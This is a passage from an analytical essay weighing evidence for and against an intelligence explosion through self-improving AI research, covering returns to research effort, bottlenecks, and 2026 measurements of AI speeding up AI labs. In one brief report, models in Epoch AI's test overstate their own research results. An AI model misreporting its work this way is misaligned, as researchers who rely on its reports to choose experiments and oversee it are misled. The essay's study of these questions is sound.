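The third premise relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the twenty-fifth is about eleven times as intelligent as the starting machine. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the series never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point, however long it continues. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as a possible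 obstacle, but he thought a lack of motivation or a decision to stop was more likely to prevent AI++.

He also described a "speed explosion", which doesn't require machines to think any better. Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the engineers are programs running on those computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. Factories would stop this long before physical limits did, because a new chip takes months to manufacture however quickly it is designed. Software improvements avoid that delay, which is why most of the current debate is about software.

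### Effort against resistance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned the question of speed into a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom used "optimisation power" to mean the amount of skilled effort going into improving a system, which differs from Yudkowsky's measure in bits. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the added effort and growth is linear. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

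Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low around the human level, partly because a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb everything on the internet. Developers have since trained their systems on most of that text, so much of this gain has already happened and can't cause a sudden jump later.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked whether a mind that uses its thinking to improve that thinking gains enough to make a larger improvement next time. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. He had earlier compared the process to a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction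 would have died out.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains for millions of years, which suggests that the benefits of extra intelligence did not fall off steeply. That inference is reasonable, but our ancestors weren't redesigning their own brains, so we can learn about the value of intelligence from their evolution, but very little about how hard it is to produce more.

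### A model with one number

Researchers now use a model that reduces the dispute to a single quantity, r. It assumes that AI does all the research on AI software using a fixed stock of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. The quantity r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the improved software does that work twice as fast. So each doubling takes

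2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, this is 0.89, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, it is 1.35, and progress slows down. The table shows how long it would take to make software about a thousand times as efficient, which is ten doublings.

| r | Each doubling takes | If the first takes a year | If the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | 17,900 years | 1,500 years |
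| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 53 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | as long | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years | 6.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 years | 2.5 months |

The starting speed of progress matters as well as whether r is above 1, which people often treat as the threshold for an explosion. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, progress slows throughout but still produces a thousandfold gain in four and a half years, which governments might still consider fast.

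The value of r determines how a lead changes over time. If efficiency doubles every year, a company six months ahead of its rival always has about 1.4 times its rival's efficiency. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, a six-month lead gives the company about 2.6 times its rival's efficiency by the end of the tenth doubling, and the ratio keeps growing.

Nobody knows r with any precision. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, then at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that r had been about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for software that recognises images. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated that r would be around 1.2 when AI takes over AI research, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance of more than three years' progress in under a year at about 60 percent, and the chance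 of more than ten years' progress at about 20 percent.

The range covers nearly everything from stagnation to upheaval. Estimating r requires a measure of research effort, and researchers usually have to use a proxy, such as the number of people publishing in a field. The value of r also won't stay constant, because software can't become more efficient forever, so even an explosion would eventually slow down.

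### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, showed that it takes more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They found a similar pattern in farming and medicine.

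The finding that ideas are getting harder to find, which sceptics about an intelligence explosion often cite, doesn't necessarily mean that r is below 1. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year while the research effort grew by about 7 percent a year. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do all their own research and manufacturing, progress would have accelerated greatly, even though every step was harder than the last. For the American economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply an r of only about 0.3. Whether the finding counts against an explosion therefore depends on whether AI software is more like chips or more like the wider economy.

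In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses Bloom and colleagues' finding along with several other objections. Like Chollet, he expects bottlenecks to slow self-improvement. He adds that physical limits will end every period of rapid growth, and that exponentially more computing power has often produced only steady gains, as in chess. Thorstad argues that people who predict an explosion need strong evidence, because they are claiming that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans.

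Thorstad is right about who has to supply the evidence. But the chess example is less damaging than it looks, because steady gains on one scale can be large on another. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a chess program's rating. Ten doublings add only 600 points, but by Elo's formula the improved program would score 97 percent against the original. A machine wouldn't have to be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people to win a contest with them, so his argument works better against Chalmers's AI++ than against a less intelligent machine.

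The researcher Sebastian Benthall made a different objection in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). He argued that much of intelligence is prediction, and that even a perfect learner can predict only as well as its data and hardware allow. Rewriting its own code doesn't give a machine new facts about the world. Benthall concluded that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the machine more intelligent, would rise as its code approached the best possible use of the available data, and that governments that wanted to control AI should watch data and hardware.

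This shows there is a ceiling, but not that today's systems are near it. They learn from far more text than any person could read, which suggests they could learn much more from the same data. In mathematics and programming, they can also generate new problems and check the answers, so they aren't limited to examples people have written. Benthall's objection is stronger for subjects like medicine, where new data come from patients.

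### One winner or a whole economy?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single project could pull away from the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously, but he denied that the gains would stay with one project. He argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that each firm depends on tools, parts and ideas from others. A project that tried to do everything itself would therefore have to out-invent everyone else combined. He also argued that a breakthrough useful enough to matter would leak out, or its owners would sell it.

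Yudkowsky replied that firms and economies had never been able to improve the brains doing the inventing, whereas a machine that improved its own design would become better at making further improvements. Those improvements might also be useless to rivals with different designs. He thought this could let a small project overtake the world in a short time.

Later events have partly contradicted both of them. The leading systems came from companies that spent billions on chips and trained on text written by millions of people, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small project with a brilliant design. But their broad abilities came largely from one general method of learning rather than from the separately accumulated knowledge of many fields that Hanson emphasised.

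It is still unclear whether useful discoveries leak. When an outside group studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic in 2026, the company redacted information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions suggest that rivals could use the discoveries, as Hanson would expect, but also that a company can keep them secret for a while. Keeping a secret for a year would be a minor advantage at the usual pace of progress and a very large one during an intelligence explosion.

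### The slowest step

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a computer gains when only part of its work speeds up. If a fraction p of a task becomes s times as fast, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the work of AI research. If it does that part ten times as fast as people, research as a whole speeds up 5.3 times. If it does that part instantly, the remaining 10 percent still takes as long as before, so research speeds up only tenfold. To get a hundredfold gain, AI would have to do at least 99 percent of the work.

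Charles Jones has built models of the whole economy on the same principle. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, because doing more of one task makes up poorly for a shortfall in another. Software accounts for roughly 2 percent of American output, so making it free and unlimited would raise total output by only about 2 percent, all else equal. Growth could still speed up dramatically, but only once machines could do nearly all the essential tasks, and Jones expects that to take much longer than automating the first few.

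Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of labour, but people reorganise their work when part of it is automated. A laboratory that could write code for free would run different experiments from one that had to pay programmers. AI might also learn to do the tasks that people still do. The law is therefore a poor guide to where progress will eventually stop, though there is still good reason to expect partial automation to speed up work less than one would guess from the number of automated tasks.

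The hardest bottleneck to remove in AI research is probably computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models on scarce chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips if this elasticity is above 1, but not if it is well below 1. In that case, researchers who think a thousand times as fast would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

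Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which means that thinking could easily replace computing. A second version assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models, which makes each experiment more expensive every year. It gave an estimate close to zero, which means that thinking could hardly replace computing at all.

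Evidence from four companies over ten years can't settle which version is right, but researchers could investigate how well discoveries made with small models work in large ones. If they usually work, a fast-thinking AI could make progress by running thousands of experiments on small models; otherwise, the supply of chips would limit how fast it could make progress.

### Half of an afternoon's work

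OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research staff were using 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. Someone still had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

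A second report followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed without help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

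The results were also uneven. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing code that runs finished models for users. Amdahl's law matters most when results are this uneven. OpenAI said in September that the tasks AI does worst would become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power might matter more as other bottlenecks disappeared.

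OpenAI also asked researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep the agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its computing power. Computing power therefore seems scarcer than staff, though answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, according to staff interviews, the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model came from people, but OpenAI's coding agent helped with key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

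### Has progress sped up?

Whether models are getting better faster matters more than how much work agents do. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credited about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

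METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The result also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

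The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, draws a startling conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Better software is only one source of progress, because companies also train on more chips. For overall progress to double, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that thinking and computing power contribute equally to research, so that

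rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power).

With the same chips, doubling or tripling the rate of progress requires four to nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas having become harder to find in the meantime, Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much, equivalent to everyone at Anthropic doing ten days' work each day. Anthropic staff informally guess that the figure is about twelve. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

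Much less dramatic assumptions fit the same result. If thinking ten times as fast has doubled the speed of research, Amdahl's law implies that AI has sped up about 56 percent of the process. Even instant thinking would then raise the speed to only 2.25 times the original, so most of the gain has already arrived. Under Cotra's formula, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in labour would make software progress ten times as fast. A single year of figures can't distinguish the two models, because their predictions differ mainly for later years.

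The speed-up also doesn't show that r is above 1. As long as companies hand over more of the work to AI each month, progress should accelerate whatever r is. The value of r only determines whether progress keeps accelerating once there is no more work to hand over.

### Inventing a training method

To take over the whole research process, AI has to produce new ideas as well as carry out other people's. Epoch AI tested this in October using an innovation published too recently for certain models to have seen. The innovation, self-distillation policy optimisation, trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. Agents had to find a technique that improved performance by as much as this one did, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

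*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that, excluding two newer models, the best result was 15 percent of the human method's gain, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. In their reports, the models overstated their results, which would be a serious problem in a laboratory that relied on such reports to choose its next experiment. The two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it.

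*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on a less clearly defined task. It gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the graders rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may favour their own approach, but they also know better than anyone which problems a good answer has to solve.

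A test by the company Prime Intellect supports the same conclusion. Some models were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Their best solutions combined techniques similar to published ones.

These failures are hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless most progress at an AI company doesn't require fundamentally new ideas, which may well be true. Much of the work is running experiments, finding faults and trying variations, and agents are already good at a lot of it. They could then speed up progress considerably as long as people supplied enough good ideas to try, though by Amdahl's law the time people took to come up with those ideas would limit the overall speedup.

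### Patel and Erdil

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was a large part of why Patel changed his mind. He accepts that AI has mostly solved problems other people posed and has rarely opened up new fields. He thinks this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want a training method that works, while mathematicians want to understand something. A persistent researcher may be able to find many improvements by combining existing ideas. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years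 earlier.

Patel's description of what companies want is convincing, but combining known ideas into a better training method is very close to what Epoch AI asked its agents to do. A proof also has to be right only once, and a computer can check it with little computation. A training method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model, and testing it there uses scarce chips. But thousands of dollars is a tiny budget for an AI company, and agents that fail with that budget might succeed with a thousand times as much.

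Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted, Erdil says the main disagreement is about what happens when the stock of chips and data stays roughly fixed. An explosion would require better AI to use those resources so much more efficiently that the loop continued through many orders of magnitude, producing something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent and expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn, to disappear quickly once machines do the research.

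A reader objected that AI did nothing so impressive at his own job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he had spent a year and a half arguing that one of those weaknesses, models' inability to learn properly, made them less productive. His new forecast only requires today's models to be good enough at AI research to build successors that are good at most jobs.

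AI research is therefore the ability to watch, and a slow spread of AI through other professions would be weak evidence against Patel. Repeated failures to invent new training methods, even with large budgets, would support Erdil, as would progress that levelled off at about twice its old speed. If models start matching the best human methods and progress keeps accelerating without a proportional increase in chips, Erdil's estimate of 10 to 20 percent will look too low.
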